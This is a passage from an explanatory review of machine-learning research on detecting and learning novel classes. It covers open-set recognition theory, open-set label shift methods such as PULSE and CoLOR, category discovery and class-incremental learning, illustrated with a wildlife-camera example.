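Huo and colleagues' own method compares the softmax probabilities with a second set of probabilities based on distances to the class averages, and treats disagreement as a sign of an unknown animal. It kept boar accuracy at 84% while rejecting 92% of unknowns. No method was best on every dataset. PostMax had the highest AUROC on the African animals (94.2%) but reached only 80.6% on the Swedish ones.

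### Are the unknown classes in benchmarks too easy?

A common objection to this evidence is that researchers choose unknowns that are much easier to recognise than the ones a deployed classifier will meet. In Huo and colleagues' Swedish test, for example, the unknowns are mostly African animals such as zebras, giraffes and baboons, which a Swedish camera is unlikely to photograph. Huo and colleagues left out badgers, probably because badgers belong to the weasel family, one of the 18 known groups. A high AUROC on this test is weak evidence that the detector would notice a new species that looks like a boar.

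Easy unknowns can also make a poor method look as good as a better one. On North American non-moths, Mahalanobis distance scores 94.4% and softmax 94.3%, but on local moths Mahalanobis distance is 13 points worse than softmax.

When known and unknown pictures come from different datasets, they may also differ in resolution, lighting or processing. A detector could separate them by these differences without recognising that the animal is new, and it might then reject a deer photographed by a new camera. Detecting a new class is a different task from detecting a change in the pictures, and the proofs about when detection is possible depend on how the two relate.

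One response has been to grade the unknown classes in a test by difficulty. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) measures difficulty by how far apart two categories are in the biological classification, so a new species in a known genus counts as close and a new order as distant. Open-Insect separates local from distant species for the same reason, and takes its main sets of known and unknown moths from similar public sources to limit other differences between the images.

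Detecting easy unknowns is still useful, though. Wildlife cameras also photograph hikers and cars, and insect traps catch many animals that aren't moths. A detector that rejects only these saves work, but its score on them isn't evidence that it can reject an animal outside the known classes, such as a badger.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether results on described species carry over to species that are probably undescribed. They set each method's threshold so that it flagged fewer than 5% of pictures from known classes, then measured how many of the Panama photographs it caught. Methods with a higher AUROC on the benchmark's local moths tended to catch more. This supports using described species as stand-ins for undescribed ones, but the test used only 197 Panama photographs, and they came from a different source than the pictures from known classes. The benchmark also leaves out low-resolution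 pictures from camera traps because too few have labels.

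## When can a new class be told apart from a shifted old one?

A score that flags a badger may also flag a boar in unfamiliar light, since neither picture resembles the training data. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a learner trained on pictures of dogs and chickens under the single label "animal". It is then shown a picture of a tiger. A tiger is an animal, so people can add it to the existing class. This is covariate shift, because the mix of pictures has changed but the probability of "animal" given the picture has not. If the classes were "dog" and "chicken" instead, the tiger would belong to a novel class.

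Liu and colleagues note that people normally decide whether something is a new class or a shifted old one, and that the decision depends on the application. Suppose the training pictures of boar show only adults, and striped piglets appear in spring. Ecologists who count species will call a piglet a boar, while a team that studies breeding may want a separate class for it. If the ecologists only wanted to tell deer from other animals, even an unseen species such as a badger would belong to a known class, "other animals".

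People can also create a novel class without any new pictures. If the ecologists have always labelled both adults and piglets "boar" and then decide to separate them, "piglet" becomes a novel class. A detector that uses only the pictures could not detect this change, because the cameras send the same pictures as before.

A detector that ranks pictures by how unfamiliar they look may reject the piglet and accept the badger, because a badger can look more like an adult boar than a piglet does. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how the classes differ in appearance. What can be guaranteed also depends on whether the learner has unlabelled pictures from the new forest.

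### Learning from the known classes alone

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when examples of known classes are enough to learn a good detector. The learner gets n labelled pictures, which are IID draws from the distribution of known animals. In deployment, a share α of the pictures comes from a second distribution, that of the novel animals. The classifier must name the known animals and give all others one extra label, "novel". Its error is

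R_α(f) = (1 − α) R_in(f) + α R_out(f)

where R_in is its error on known animals and R_out is the share of novel animals that it fails to reject.

Each possible forest has its own pair of known and novel distributions. Detection is learnable for a set of forests if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest its family of classifiers can achieve, at a rate that holds for every forest in the set. In the main results, the algorithm must do this for every value of α, because the training pictures contain no information about α.

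A classifier can't reliably tell known and novel animals apart when both can produce the same picture. Suppose the only known animal is the boar, and 10% of boar pictures and 30% of badger pictures show the same dark silhouette. A classifier that makes no other mistakes must either accept all silhouettes as boars or reject them all as novel. If badgers make up 10% of the pictures, accepting silhouettes misclassifies 3% of all pictures and rejecting them misclassifies 9%. If badgers make up half, the errors are 15% and 5%. The better choice depends on how common badgers are, which can't be learned from boar pictures alone.

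Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm succeeds if the two distributions can be anything. They prove a similar result for AUROC, although that measure doesn't depend on how common novel pictures are.

Even if the supports of the known and novel classes are disjoint, so that no picture could come from both a known and a novel animal class, this isn't enough for a family of classifiers with a finite VC dimension to learn to tell them apart. Fang and colleagues show this under mild conditions on what the family can accept and reject. In ordinary PAC learning, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning.

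Fang and colleagues do find cases where detection is learnable. In one, the number of possible inputs is finite, known and new classes share no inputs, and the learner can choose from almost every possible rule for accepting and rejecting inputs. The number of possible digital pictures is finite, but this is little help in practice. In the worst case, the learner would have to see a large share of all possible pictures of known animals, far more than anyone could collect. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

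### Uniform and non-uniform guarantees

Garov and Chaudhuri reached less pessimistic results by distinguishing two kinds of learnability. If detection is uniformly learnable, the ecologists can work out in advance how many pictures will be enough, for a given error and confidence, in every forest that meets the assumptions. If it is only non-uniformly learnable, the algorithm still eventually stops and returns a good detector, but the number of pictures required depends on the forest, and no upper limit holds for all such forests.

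The table shows what they proved for pictures described by two or more numerical features.

| Assumption about known and novel pictures | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| The supports are disjoint | No | No |
| The supports are more than a fixed distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the known support has a limited diameter |
| The supports are disjoint, and the density of known or of novel pictures changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the known support has a limited diameter |
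| The supports are disjoint, and the known support is convex | No | No |
| The same, and the known pictures have a density | Yes | No, even with a limited diameter |

The learner has to know τ, the maximum diameter and the degree of smoothness in advance.

Disjoint supports are not enough to tell a new class from an old one, because infinitely many pairs of distributions fit any finite sample. For example, suppose each picture is a single number between 0 and 1. The known animals produce a million different values scattered at random over this range, and the novel animals produce another million. After a hundred training pictures, nearly every later picture has a value the learner has never seen, and its position doesn't indicate which group it belongs to. More training pictures would help with this pair, but for any sample size there is another pair with many more values. Garov and Chaudhuri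 prove that no rule can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of pictures that are novel. If 10% are novel, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error of a classifier that accepts everything.

This impossibility holds even for non-uniform learning and with no restriction on the family of rules. It also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a family with finite VC dimension contains a perfect detector. The counterexample uses a family with a VC dimension of only 1.

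The difficulty disappears if every picture of a novel animal is more than a fixed distance τ from every picture of a known one. The learner can then accept everything within τ of a training picture and reject the rest. It never accepts a novel animal, and it wrongly rejects fewer known animals as the training pictures cover more of the region that known animals occupy.

By a rough count, the number of training pictures this may take rises steeply with the number of features. With one feature, a known region of length 1 and τ = 0.1, ten cells cover the region, and a single training picture in a cell makes the learner accept the whole cell. With n training pictures, the expected share of known pictures that fall in cells with no training pictures is at most 10/(en), where e is about 2.718, so about 370 training pictures bring it below 1%. With ten features, the same argument needs 10¹⁵ cells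 for a cube with sides of length 1, and about 37 quadrillion training pictures. If the known region can be of any size, no fixed number is enough, and the guarantee is only non-uniform.

Smoothness has a similar effect but doesn't require a strict gap. If the density of novel pictures can change only gradually and must be zero wherever known animals occur, few novel pictures can be close to the known ones. This condition is more relevant for animals that look alike.

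If the known region is convex, any point between two known pictures also belongs to it, so the learner can accept everything that lies between its training pictures. However, if nearly all known pictures lie on the edge of a circle, the shape that joins the training pictures touches the edge only at those pictures and misses almost all other known pictures. This cannot happen if the distribution of known pictures has a density, because the edge then has probability zero.

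*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies the closely related problem of learning a region only from examples inside it. If the region is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, the learner can take the smallest such rectangle around its examples, which never extends outside the true one. If the region is everything on one side of a straight line, the learner needs examples from both sides. With examples from only one side, many lines fit, and they divide the rest of the plane differently.

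A proper learner, which must choose a region from the given family, needs more than a finite VC dimension. For any set of examples, the family must also contain a list of regions that fit them. The same limit on the list's length must hold for every set of examples, and any point that the examples don't force the region to include must lie in only a small fraction of the listed regions. The learner can then pick a region from the list at random and will seldom accept any particular novel picture. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) reports that if the proper learner may not choose at random, ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot settle learnability.

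Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work as well as they do, despite these results, because real data and benchmarks may satisfy the more favourable conditions, or because typical samples are easier than worst cases. They point out that known and novel images often lie far apart in the internal features of a well-trained network. This is plausible for zebras in a Swedish test, but less so for moths that even specialists find hard to separate. Finding such a gap on a benchmark also doesn't show that there is one between boar and badgers.

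These theorems assume that known animals keep the same distribution after training, so none of them shows how to tell a badger from a shifted boar. A boar in new light would count as out-of-distribution if it fell outside the old support. To tell such a boar from a badger, the learner needs some information about the new forest.

### A class whose share rises from zero

Unlabelled pictures from the second forest can provide this information. In data-shift terms, the arrival of badgers is a prior probability shift in which the probability of one class rises from zero. The usual corrections don't work here, because they need every class to have occurred in training.

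Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, named this problem open-set label shift. The known classes may change their proportions but not their appearance, and one new class may arrive. One of their examples is a system that diagnoses diseases when a new one, such as COVID-19, appears. If π_j is the share of class j in the second forest, the pictures there follow the mixture

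P_te(x) = Σ_j π_j P(x | j) + π_new P(x | new)

where the sum runs over the known classes. The learner can estimate P_te(x) from the new pictures and each P(x | j) from the old ones. It has to find the shares and the appearance of the new class.

Without further assumptions, there is no single answer, as Siyan Liu, Yukun Liu and colleagues (2025) show with a short calculation in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*. Suppose 80% of the new pictures show known animals and 20% show badgers. The same pictures would arise if only 60% showed known animals and 40% showed a new species, half of whose pictures looked exactly like the known animals. The new species could even account for every picture.

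More pictures do not help tell a new class apart from a shifted old one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that the same holds for data shift in general unless an assumption links training and deployment.

Garg and colleagues prove that the shares have a unique solution under a condition they call strong positivity. Each known class must sometimes produce pictures that no other class, known or new, ever produces. Suppose only deer have antlers, which are visible in 30% of the old deer pictures. If antlers appear in 12% of the new pictures, deer must make up 0.12/0.30 = 40% of them. Similar signs might put foxes and boar at 20% each. The remaining 20% must then belong to the new class, and subtraction shows what it looks like:

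P(x | new) = ( P_te(x) − Σ_j π_j P(x | j) ) / π_new

Bayes' theorem then gives a classifier with a "new" class, without any labelled badgers. The method allows badgers and boar to share some silhouettes because the new pictures show how common badgers are, which training data alone could not.

A different condition, separability, is also sufficient. It requires that the new class never produces an input that a known class could, and that the known classes differ enough for their shares to be worked out together. Garg and colleagues also give a weaker condition, necessary but not sufficient, which requires only that there is some set of inputs that the new class never produces and on which the known classes differ this much.

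The PULSE method does not need anyone to point out antlers. It trains an ordinary classifier on the old pictures and looks for a confidence level above which nearly every picture the classifier assigns to a class really belongs to it. PULSE uses these confident pictures in place of pictures with antlers to estimate the relative shares of the known classes, then resamples the old pictures to match. It then trains a second classifier to separate the resampled pictures from the new ones, leaving out the new pictures that look most like known animals.

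Errors add up in the simpler method of estimating each known class's share separately and subtracting the total from 100%. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, its estimate of the new class's share was off by 30 percentage points, compared with 8 for PULSE. On CIFAR-10, PULSE classified 86.1% of the new images correctly, compared with 70.4% for the best earlier method for open-set domain adaptation, which allows both new classes and changes in known ones.

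These tests suited PULSE in two ways. Garg and colleagues created the shifts by resampling, so the appearance of each known class stayed the same. The new class also made up 22% to 64% of the images, whereas a new species in a forest would usually be much rarer.

### Allowing the new class to overlap

Strong positivity excludes some very ordinary cases. Two normal distributions, for instance, overlap everywhere, so neither has a region to itself. Siyan Liu and colleagues replace the condition with an assumption about the shape of the distributions:

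P(x | k) = P(x | 0) exp( a_k + b_k · φ(x) )

Here class 0 is one of the known classes, φ(x) is a list of features chosen in advance, and a_k and b_k are numbers that the method estimates for each other class, including the new one. This form rules out the imaginary species that looks like known animals half the time, because its density would be a sum of several exponential terms, which generally cannot be written this way.

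They tested their method on 2,000 mobile phones in four equally common price ranges, treating the most expensive range as new. That range made up 40% of the unlabelled phones, and their method estimated 41.4% (95% confidence interval 38.7% to 44.2%). PULSE's estimate was similarly close, at 38.8%, but it estimated the share of one known range at 36.8% when the true share was 20%. Their method classified 94.5% of phones correctly, compared with 78.9% for PULSE.

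Price ranges have a natural order, which may make it easier to extrapolate from cheap phones to expensive ones, while deer, foxes, boar and badgers have no such order. The ecologists could check whether the formula fits the known animals, but that wouldn't show that it fits an animal they have never seen.

### When the known animals change too

Both methods assume that each known animal looks the same in the second forest. Suppose half of the antlered deer have shed their antlers by the time the new pictures are taken. Antlers now appear in 15% of deer pictures, so they appear in 6% of all new pictures. The earlier calculation gives deer a share of 0.06/0.30 = 20% instead of 40%, and assigns the missing 20% to the new class. That class's estimated share rises from 20% to 40%, although the share of badgers has not changed.

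Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, call any change in the distribution of the known classes "background shift". They prove that strong positivity is no longer enough under background shift. For any algorithm, there are cases where strong positivity holds and some classifier could make no errors, but the algorithm's expected error is at least 50%.

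The method's own guarantee rests on two conditions. Some classifier in the family must be able to separate the new class perfectly from the known ones. Every kind of picture of a known animal that appears in deployment must also have been possible in training, even if it was much rarer. Under these conditions, a picture that could not have come from the first forest must show a new animal. Antlerless deer cause no trouble, because the first forest had them too. But if it never snowed there, a deer in snow looks as new as a badger, and the method has no basis for telling them apart.

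A classifier trained only to distinguish old pictures from new ones, called a domain discriminator, often fails to pick out the new class. Suppose night pictures rise from 20% to 80% and badgers, the new class, make up 5% of the new pictures. With equal numbers of old and new pictures, the rule "night pictures are new" is right 80% of the time. A rule that picks out exactly the badgers is right only 52.5% of the time, because it labels the other 95% of new pictures as old, so the discriminator learns to recognise night instead.

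CoLOR, a method by Chaudhari and colleagues, uses a different criterion. It looks for a rule that flags a required share of the new pictures and as few old ones as possible. Since the right share is unknown, CoLOR trains detectors for several values at once. Among the detectors that flag fewer than 1% of the old pictures held back from training, it keeps the one that flags the most new pictures. The badger rule meets the 1% limit, but the night rule fails because it flags 20% of the old pictures.

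With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a domain discriminator would also find the badgers, because only they would be certain to come from the second forest. CoLOR has an advantage when data are limited. In a simplified model with more parameters than examples, Chaudhari and colleagues prove that a version of their rule can have an AUROC above 90% while the discriminator does worse than chance. This happens when the new class is rare and the known class has shifted noticeably.

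In the main experiment, the known classes were indoor scenes, such as shops and workplaces, and the new class was a category of outdoor scene. The new class made up 7% of the unlabelled images on average. Chaudhari and colleagues created the background shift by changing the mix of subtypes within each known class. The table gives average results in per cent. ZOC is a detector built on CLIP that does not train on the old or new images.

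| Method | AUROC without background shift | AUROC with it | AUPR without background shift | AUPR with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain discriminator | 100 | 91 | 100 | 54 |
| PULSE | 82 | 73 | 20 | 15 |
| ZOC | 82 | 82 | 22 | 23 |
| CoLOR | 100 | 98 | 99 | 91 |

The discriminator's AUPR fell from 100% to 54% with background shift, the clearest sign of how much this shift matters. PULSE did poorly even without the shift, perhaps because the new class was so small. Chaudhari and colleagues found that existing methods generally get worse as the new class gets rarer.

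CoLOR's lead was much smaller on other data. Its AUROC was 79% on product reviews, against 76% for the best alternative, and 77% against 76% on CIFAR-100. All these shifts were designed to keep the old and new supports overlapping, so the results don't show what happens when known classes change in ways absent from the training data, as with the deer in snow.

### Are novel classes harder than other shifts?

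Liu and colleagues claimed in 2021 that other shifts are relatively easy for a system that can deal with novel classes. The claim is most convincing for shifts that produce unfamiliar pictures. The system flags the piglet, a person gives it an existing label, and the system trains on it. If anything, this is easier than handling a new label, because the classifier needs no extra class.

The claim fails when the individual pictures stay familiar. If boar become three times as common, no single picture is unusual enough for a novelty detector to flag, so nobody relabels anything and the classifier's boundary stays in the wrong place. The scene experiment is also evidence against the claim, because the domain discriminator found new classes almost perfectly until the known classes shifted.

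Moreno-Torres and colleagues were much more pessimistic about data shift in 2012. They called concept shift the hardest type that researchers had tackled, and thought simultaneous changes in both factors of the distribution were impossible to solve at the time. They weren't comparing these shifts with novel classes, but a novel class can arrive alongside such changes. If badgers arrive and nothing else changes, every known animal looks the same as before, and the problem is only an extended form of prior probability shift. If the boar also grow winter coats, the problem includes the kind of simultaneous change that they considered impossible to solve.

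The work on background shift shows that part of this problem is solvable. Under Chaudhari and colleagues' two conditions, a learner can find the badgers even if the known animals change in both proportion and appearance. Their analysis does not cover telling the shifted deer from the shifted boar, and they refer to earlier work on domain adaptation for that. In the scene experiment, CoLOR classified 83% of the known scenes correctly, compared with 72% for a classifier trained only on the old images. Replacing that classifier's features with CLIP's raised its accuracy to 97%, so better features helped more than the new method.

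Novel classes are thus not always harder or easier to deal with than other shifts. A wallaby that resembles nothing in the first forest is easier to detect than a change in the labelling rules, which does not show in unlabelled pictures. A badger that resembles a boar, in a forest where the boar have changed too, is harder to deal with than a change only in the proportions of known animals. Jeon and colleagues found changes even at fixed sites, so simultaneous changes are probably more common with wildlife cameras than Moreno-Torres and colleagues expected.

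## How does a system learn the new classes it has found?

After a detector flags forty badger pictures, the system still needs the labelling and learning steps of Bendale and Boult's open-world recognition before its classifier can name a badger. Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning After Model Deployment* that Bendale and Boult's method adds classes incrementally, but only before deployment. Once deployed, it classifies known inputs and detects unknown ones without learning from them.

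### Three steps and who starts them

Liu and colleagues divide the cycle for a self-initiated learner into three steps:

1. Detect inputs that belong to none of the known classes.
2. Group these inputs, get a label for each group, collect more examples if there are too few, and set up a new learning task.
3. Learn the new task incrementally, without retraining on the old classes.

One example is a robot that greets hotel guests by name. When it detects a stranger, it welcomes him and asks his name. He answers "David", and the robot takes some pictures of him, labels them "David" and learns to recognise him. The next time he walks in, it greets him by name. The robot doesn't have to group unknown examples into classes first, because it has only one stranger in front of it. More pictures give it more examples, but David wears the same coat in all of them.

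In ordinary open-world learning, the robot would only save its pictures of strangers, and the hotel's staff and engineers would decide when to label them and update the classifier.

The 2022 revision by Liu and colleagues makes the same distinction in robotics. Some earlier robots also learned incrementally, but a human teacher chose which new objects to name for them, so they didn't have to detect gaps in their own knowledge.

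### Describing a novelty before responding

Liu and colleagues want the robot to characterise a novelty before responding, by describing it in terms of what the system already knows, because a stranger in the lobby may be delivering a parcel and an unfamiliar shape may be a dog. A person with luggage is probably a guest, so the robot asks for a name. It ignores a person without luggage, who has nothing to do with its task. If the newcomer looks like an animal, the robot reports it to an employee and learns to recognise it. If the robot can't characterise the novelty at all, it uses a default response, such as doing nothing or calling the staff. For a self-driving car, the default would be to slow down.

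Characterisation takes a lot of prior knowledge, but Liu and colleagues suggest working backwards from the possible responses, since most applications have only a few. A car can slow down, stop or swerve, so it has to detect whether a new object is moving and in which direction, but it doesn't have to identify the object. The wildlife cameras might only need to choose among three responses, which is much easier than identifying an animal's species. They could send a picture of an animal to a ranger to identify, discard a picture of a hiker, or report a fault if there is dirt on the lens.

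Another way to characterise a novelty is to compare it with the known classes. To avoid a collision, a self-driving car that detects something resembling a pig can sensibly react as it would to a pig. In a species count, the same rule would repeat the closed-world mistake of labelling a badger as a boar.

Liu and colleagues describe CML, a working system that turns typed commands into actions. If a user types "turn off the light in the kitchen" and CML doesn't recognise the wording, it identifies the part it can interpret and offers a short list of actions, such as switching the light off or on. The user's choice becomes the label from which CML learns the new wording. To avoid annoying people, CML limits the number of questions, and if it can barely interpret a command, it prompts the user for the command again instead of listing random options.

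CML starts its own learning, but in this example it learns a new wording for an action it already had. For the wildlife cameras, this is closer to learning that a striped piglet is a boar than to adding a class for badgers.

### Asking people or grouping automatically

People usually give better labels than an algorithm, but they have limited time for questions. Category discovery reduces the number of questions by sorting unlabelled inputs into groups, guided by the labelled examples of known classes. *Category Discovery* (He, Liu and Han, 2025) distinguishes two main versions. Novel category discovery assumes that every unlabelled input belongs to a new class. Generalised category discovery allows a mixture of known and new classes, which suits a folder of flagged pictures better because some of them will show deer.

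Many methods compute features for each picture with a neural network and then apply k-means clustering. This algorithm places k centres among the pictures, assigns each picture to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pictures, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The groups have no names, so researchers score them by finding the best match between groups and true classes. Suppose one group holds four badgers and one wallaby, and another holds two badgers and three wallabies. Matching the first group to badgers and the second to wallabies makes seven of the ten pictures correct, for a clustering accuracy of 70%. A ranger would still have to name each group, which means giving two labels instead of ten.

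Accuracy on standard tests has risen quickly. One test uses photographs of 200 bird species, with labelled examples for half the species. On this test, He and colleagues list an accuracy of 60.3% for SimGCD, a widely used method from 2023, and 79.8% for the more recent HypCD, both with features from a network called DINO. Using better features from its successor, DINOv2, raises each figure by about 11 points, to 71.5% and 90.7%.

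These tests are easier than sorting flagged pictures from a forest. About two thirds of the unlabelled bird photographs show new species, whereas new animals may be very rare in the forest. Most studies also measure accuracy on the same unlabelled pictures that the method trained on, and most use pictures that each show a single object. When new bird species arrive in successive batches, the best of seven methods in the survey's comparison reaches only 55.5% accuracy, and 48.6% on the new species.

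### How many new classes are there?

Even a perfect clustering algorithm needs some indication of which grouping is wanted. *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2023) demonstrates this with Clevr-4, a collection of computer-generated scenes. The scenes vary in their objects' shape, texture, colour and number (one to ten), with ten possibilities for each. People could therefore sort the same images into ten classes in four equally valid ways, and an image's class under one scheme gives no information about its class under another.

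With DINOv2 features, k-means had an accuracy of 98.1% for shape but was close to chance for texture (11.6%), colour (11.6%) and number (12.8%). With features from another network, MAE, it did best on colour. An algorithm that produces a single grouping can't do well on all four, because the four schemes are independent.

Labelled examples can show which scheme people want. When Vaze and colleagues supplied labels for five of the ten classes in each scheme, SimGCD with DINOv2 reached 87.4% accuracy for colour and 76.5% for texture, but only 51.3% for number. *GET* (2024), a method that also uses text-related features from CLIP, reached 90.0% for texture, compared with 83.1% for SimGCD with CLIP features.

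Wildlife pictures can also be grouped by species, age, time of day or camera. With no information except that some pictures are unfamiliar, an algorithm might create a class of night pictures. The labels "deer", "fox" and "boar" suggest that the ecologists want species, but, as with the striped piglets, they don't determine how fine the classes should be. *Open-World Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about dogs, which people may want to label as dogs or by breed.

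The number of classes depends on this choice too. One common method runs k-means with different numbers of groups and keeps the number that best reproduces the labelled classes. This method assumes that people want the new classes to be about as broad as the old ones. For the 200 bird species, He and colleagues list estimates from seven methods with DINO features, which range from 170 to 231.

Some human help sometimes improves the estimate of the number of classes. He and colleagues also tested a method in which people judge whether two pictures show the same class, for 0.1% of the possible pairs of labelled pictures. Its estimate was close for bird species, at 202, but too high for types of aircraft, at 123 when there were 100.

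### Detection errors in the training data

Kim and colleagues warn that detection mistakes carry over into learning. Without people, there is generally no way to check what the detector has flagged. A ranger who checks each flagged picture can at least keep deer and boar out of the new badger class.

But the ranger can't correct the badger pictures that the detector missed, because the system never flags them for review. These are probably the badgers that look most like boar. The system then learns the new class mainly from badgers that are easy to recognize, without the pictures that would most help it separate badgers from boar.

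### Adding a class without losing the old ones

A neural network uses many of the same weights for all its classes. If the ecologists continue training it on badger pictures alone, each update shifts the weights towards answering "badger", and there are no deer, fox or boar pictures to counter this. The network may soon label every picture "badger". This loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. Retraining on all the old and new pictures avoids it, but the ecologists must have kept the old pictures and must retrain on everything for each new class.

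Class-incremental learning tries to avoid this problem. The classifier learns classes in successive batches, called tasks, with little or no access to earlier data, and must then tell all the classes apart. In the easier setting of task-incremental learning, the classifier is told which task each test picture belongs to. Kim and colleagues note that several methods can already do this without forgetting.

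Class-incremental learning is harder because the system must learn to tell old classes from new ones as well as remember the old ones. A network that learned boar last year and learns badgers now never trains on the two together, so it could retain everything it learned about boar without learning which features separate them from badgers.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Regularisation penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks.
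- Replay stores some old pictures and mixes them with the new ones. A variant trains a second network to generate substitutes for the old pictures.
- Parameter isolation reserves part of the network for each task.

Kaymak and colleagues compared existing methods on three image collections, first with the new classes arriving in random order and then in five successive batches. LwF, which uses regularisation and stores no old images, had an average accuracy of 59.3% with random order but 25.0% with batches. MIR, which replays up to 5,000 stored images, dropped from 85.8% accuracy to 77.9%. With random order, each new class keeps reappearing, so the network is less likely to forget it.

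### Why learning new classes depends on detection

Kim and colleagues divide class-incremental learning into two problems. Suppose the first task taught the classifier deer, fox and boar, and the second taught it badger and wallaby. The probability that a picture x shows a boar is then

P(boar | x) = P(boar | first task, x) × P(first task | x)

The first factor is within-task prediction, which chooses among the classes of one task. The second is task prediction, which chooses the task. If the classifier gives boar a 90% probability among the first task's three animals, and gives that task an 80% probability, the overall probability of boar is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A classifier that is excellent within each task can still do badly overall if it often picks the wrong task.

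The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−ln 0.72 = −ln 0.9 − ln 0.8, or about 0.33 = 0.11 + 0.22

If the within-task loss is at most ε and the task-prediction loss is at most δ, the total loss is at most ε + δ.

Task prediction is closely related to out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Suppose each task has a detector that gives the probability that a picture belongs to that task. For the first detector, badgers and wallabies count as OOD, although the system has learned them in another task. Dividing each detector's output by the sum of the outputs gives a probability for each task. If the first detector gives a boar picture 0.9 and the second gives it 0.3, the first task's probability is 0.9/1.2, or 75%.

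Kim and colleagues prove that the task-prediction loss goes to zero as the detectors' losses do. But small errors add up when there are many tasks. With 20 tasks, the correct task's detector might output 0.95 and the other 19 might output 0.05 each. Every detector is then nearly right, but the correct task's share of the total output is only 0.95/1.90, or 50%.

They also prove the converse, that a class-incremental classifier with a loss of at most η yields a within-task predictor, a task predictor and a detector for each task, all with losses of at most η. For a picture of a boar, for example, the classifier's probabilities for deer, fox and boar add up to the probability of the first task. This sum is at least as large as the probability of boar alone, so the task predictor's loss is no larger than the classifier's. The probability that the picture does not belong to the second task is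 also at least as large as that of boar, so the same is true of the second task's detector.

Good class-incremental learning therefore requires good detection of inputs from other tasks, whatever method the classifier uses. But this covers only classes the system has learned, so a classifier could separate all five animals perfectly and still label a raccoon, which it has not learned, as a badger.

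To handle novel inputs, Kim and colleagues add an extra task for "none of the learned tasks". Its score is found by taking, for each learned task, the probability that the picture does not belong to it, and multiplying these probabilities together. If both detectors give a raccoon 0.1, this score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The three scores add up to 1.01, so "none" gets a probability of about 80%. With this addition, open-world class-incremental learning is good if and only if both within-task prediction and detection, including detection of novel inputs, are good.

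The theorems apply to a classifier that is already trained and don't cover how to train one. They assume that no input could belong to two classes, which excludes a dark silhouette that could be a boar or a badger. They also don't guarantee that a system can learn a good enough detector, and Fang and colleagues' results show that this is sometimes impossible.

The theory suggests combining a task-incremental method that doesn't forget with a strong detector. Kim and colleagues combined HAT, which protects the parts of a network that each task uses, with a detector called CSI. They report that this combination, which stores no old pictures, clearly outperformed strong existing methods.

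### A classifier that learns while in use

Kaymak and colleagues built PLDA, a system that avoids forgetting by not training a neural network after deployment. A pretrained network with fixed weights turns each picture into a list of features. PLDA then uses linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that assumes the features of each class follow a normal distribution. Each class has its own mean, but all classes share one covariance matrix, which PLDA estimates from the initial classes and then leaves fixed.

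Learning a new class only requires a running mean. If z is the feature list of a newly labelled picture and n is the number of earlier examples of its class, the update is

μ ← (nμ + z) / (n + 1)

Suppose the mean of one feature over four badger pictures is 2.0, and a fifth badger picture has a value of 3.0. The new badger mean is (4 × 2.0 + 3.0)/5 = 2.2. The means for deer, fox and boar stay the same. Accuracy on those animals can still fall a little, because some boar pictures may be closer to the new badger mean than to the boar mean.

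For each incoming picture, PLDA follows these steps:

1. Compute the picture's features and their Mahalanobis distance to the class means.
2. Treat the picture as unfamiliar if it is too far from every well-learned class, or if it is closest to a class that is still new.
3. Ask a person for the label of an unfamiliar picture.
4. If the label is one of the original classes, change nothing. Otherwise, create the class or update its mean.

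PLDA treats a class as well learned after 30 updates. Until then, it keeps requesting labels for pictures that resemble that class, so the early badger pictures, for example, help it find more badgers. This raised the detection F-score on CIFAR-100 from 74.5% to 79.7%. The F-score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is high only if both are high.

The shared covariance matrix helps when there are few examples. With a separate matrix for each new class, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 85.3% to 82.9%, probably because a few dozen pictures are not enough to estimate how all the features vary together.

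### How well PLDA works

In the tests, half of the classes were known at the start, with 450 or 4,500 training images each. Fifty images of every class, old and new, then arrived in random order. The table gives the results in per cent for the version that uses relative Mahalanobis distance, which is an image's distance to a class minus its distance to the initial training data as a whole. The last two columns give the results for the same features when a system learns all the classes together, either with linear discriminant analysis or by fine-tuning the network.

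| Image collection | Detection F-score | PLDA accuracy | Joint discriminant analysis | Joint fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.7 | 96.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.7 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 89.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 80.6 | 81.7 | 81.9 | 85.9 |
| Average | 78.7 | 87.9 | 88.2 | 89.6 |

PLDA's average accuracy is only 1.7 points below that of joint fine-tuning. It is more than four points behind on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet but ahead on CIFAR-10, where fine-tuning does poorly because the old classes have 90 times as many examples as the new ones. PLDA is within half a point of joint discriminant analysis on every collection, so learning the classes one picture at a time barely reduces accuracy. The larger gaps with fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet come from leaving the network's features unchanged.

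PLDA also outperformed seven existing continual-learning methods, although Kaymak and colleagues gave those methods perfect detection. The best of them, MIR, averaged 85.8%. When the new classes arrived in five batches, PLDA's accuracy hardly changed, at 87.4%.

These accuracies measure how well PLDA classifies a separate test set at the end, so they don't include its earlier mistakes. If PLDA accepted a badger as a boar on the first day, that mistake wouldn't lower the final figure, but it would still be in the ecologists' records.

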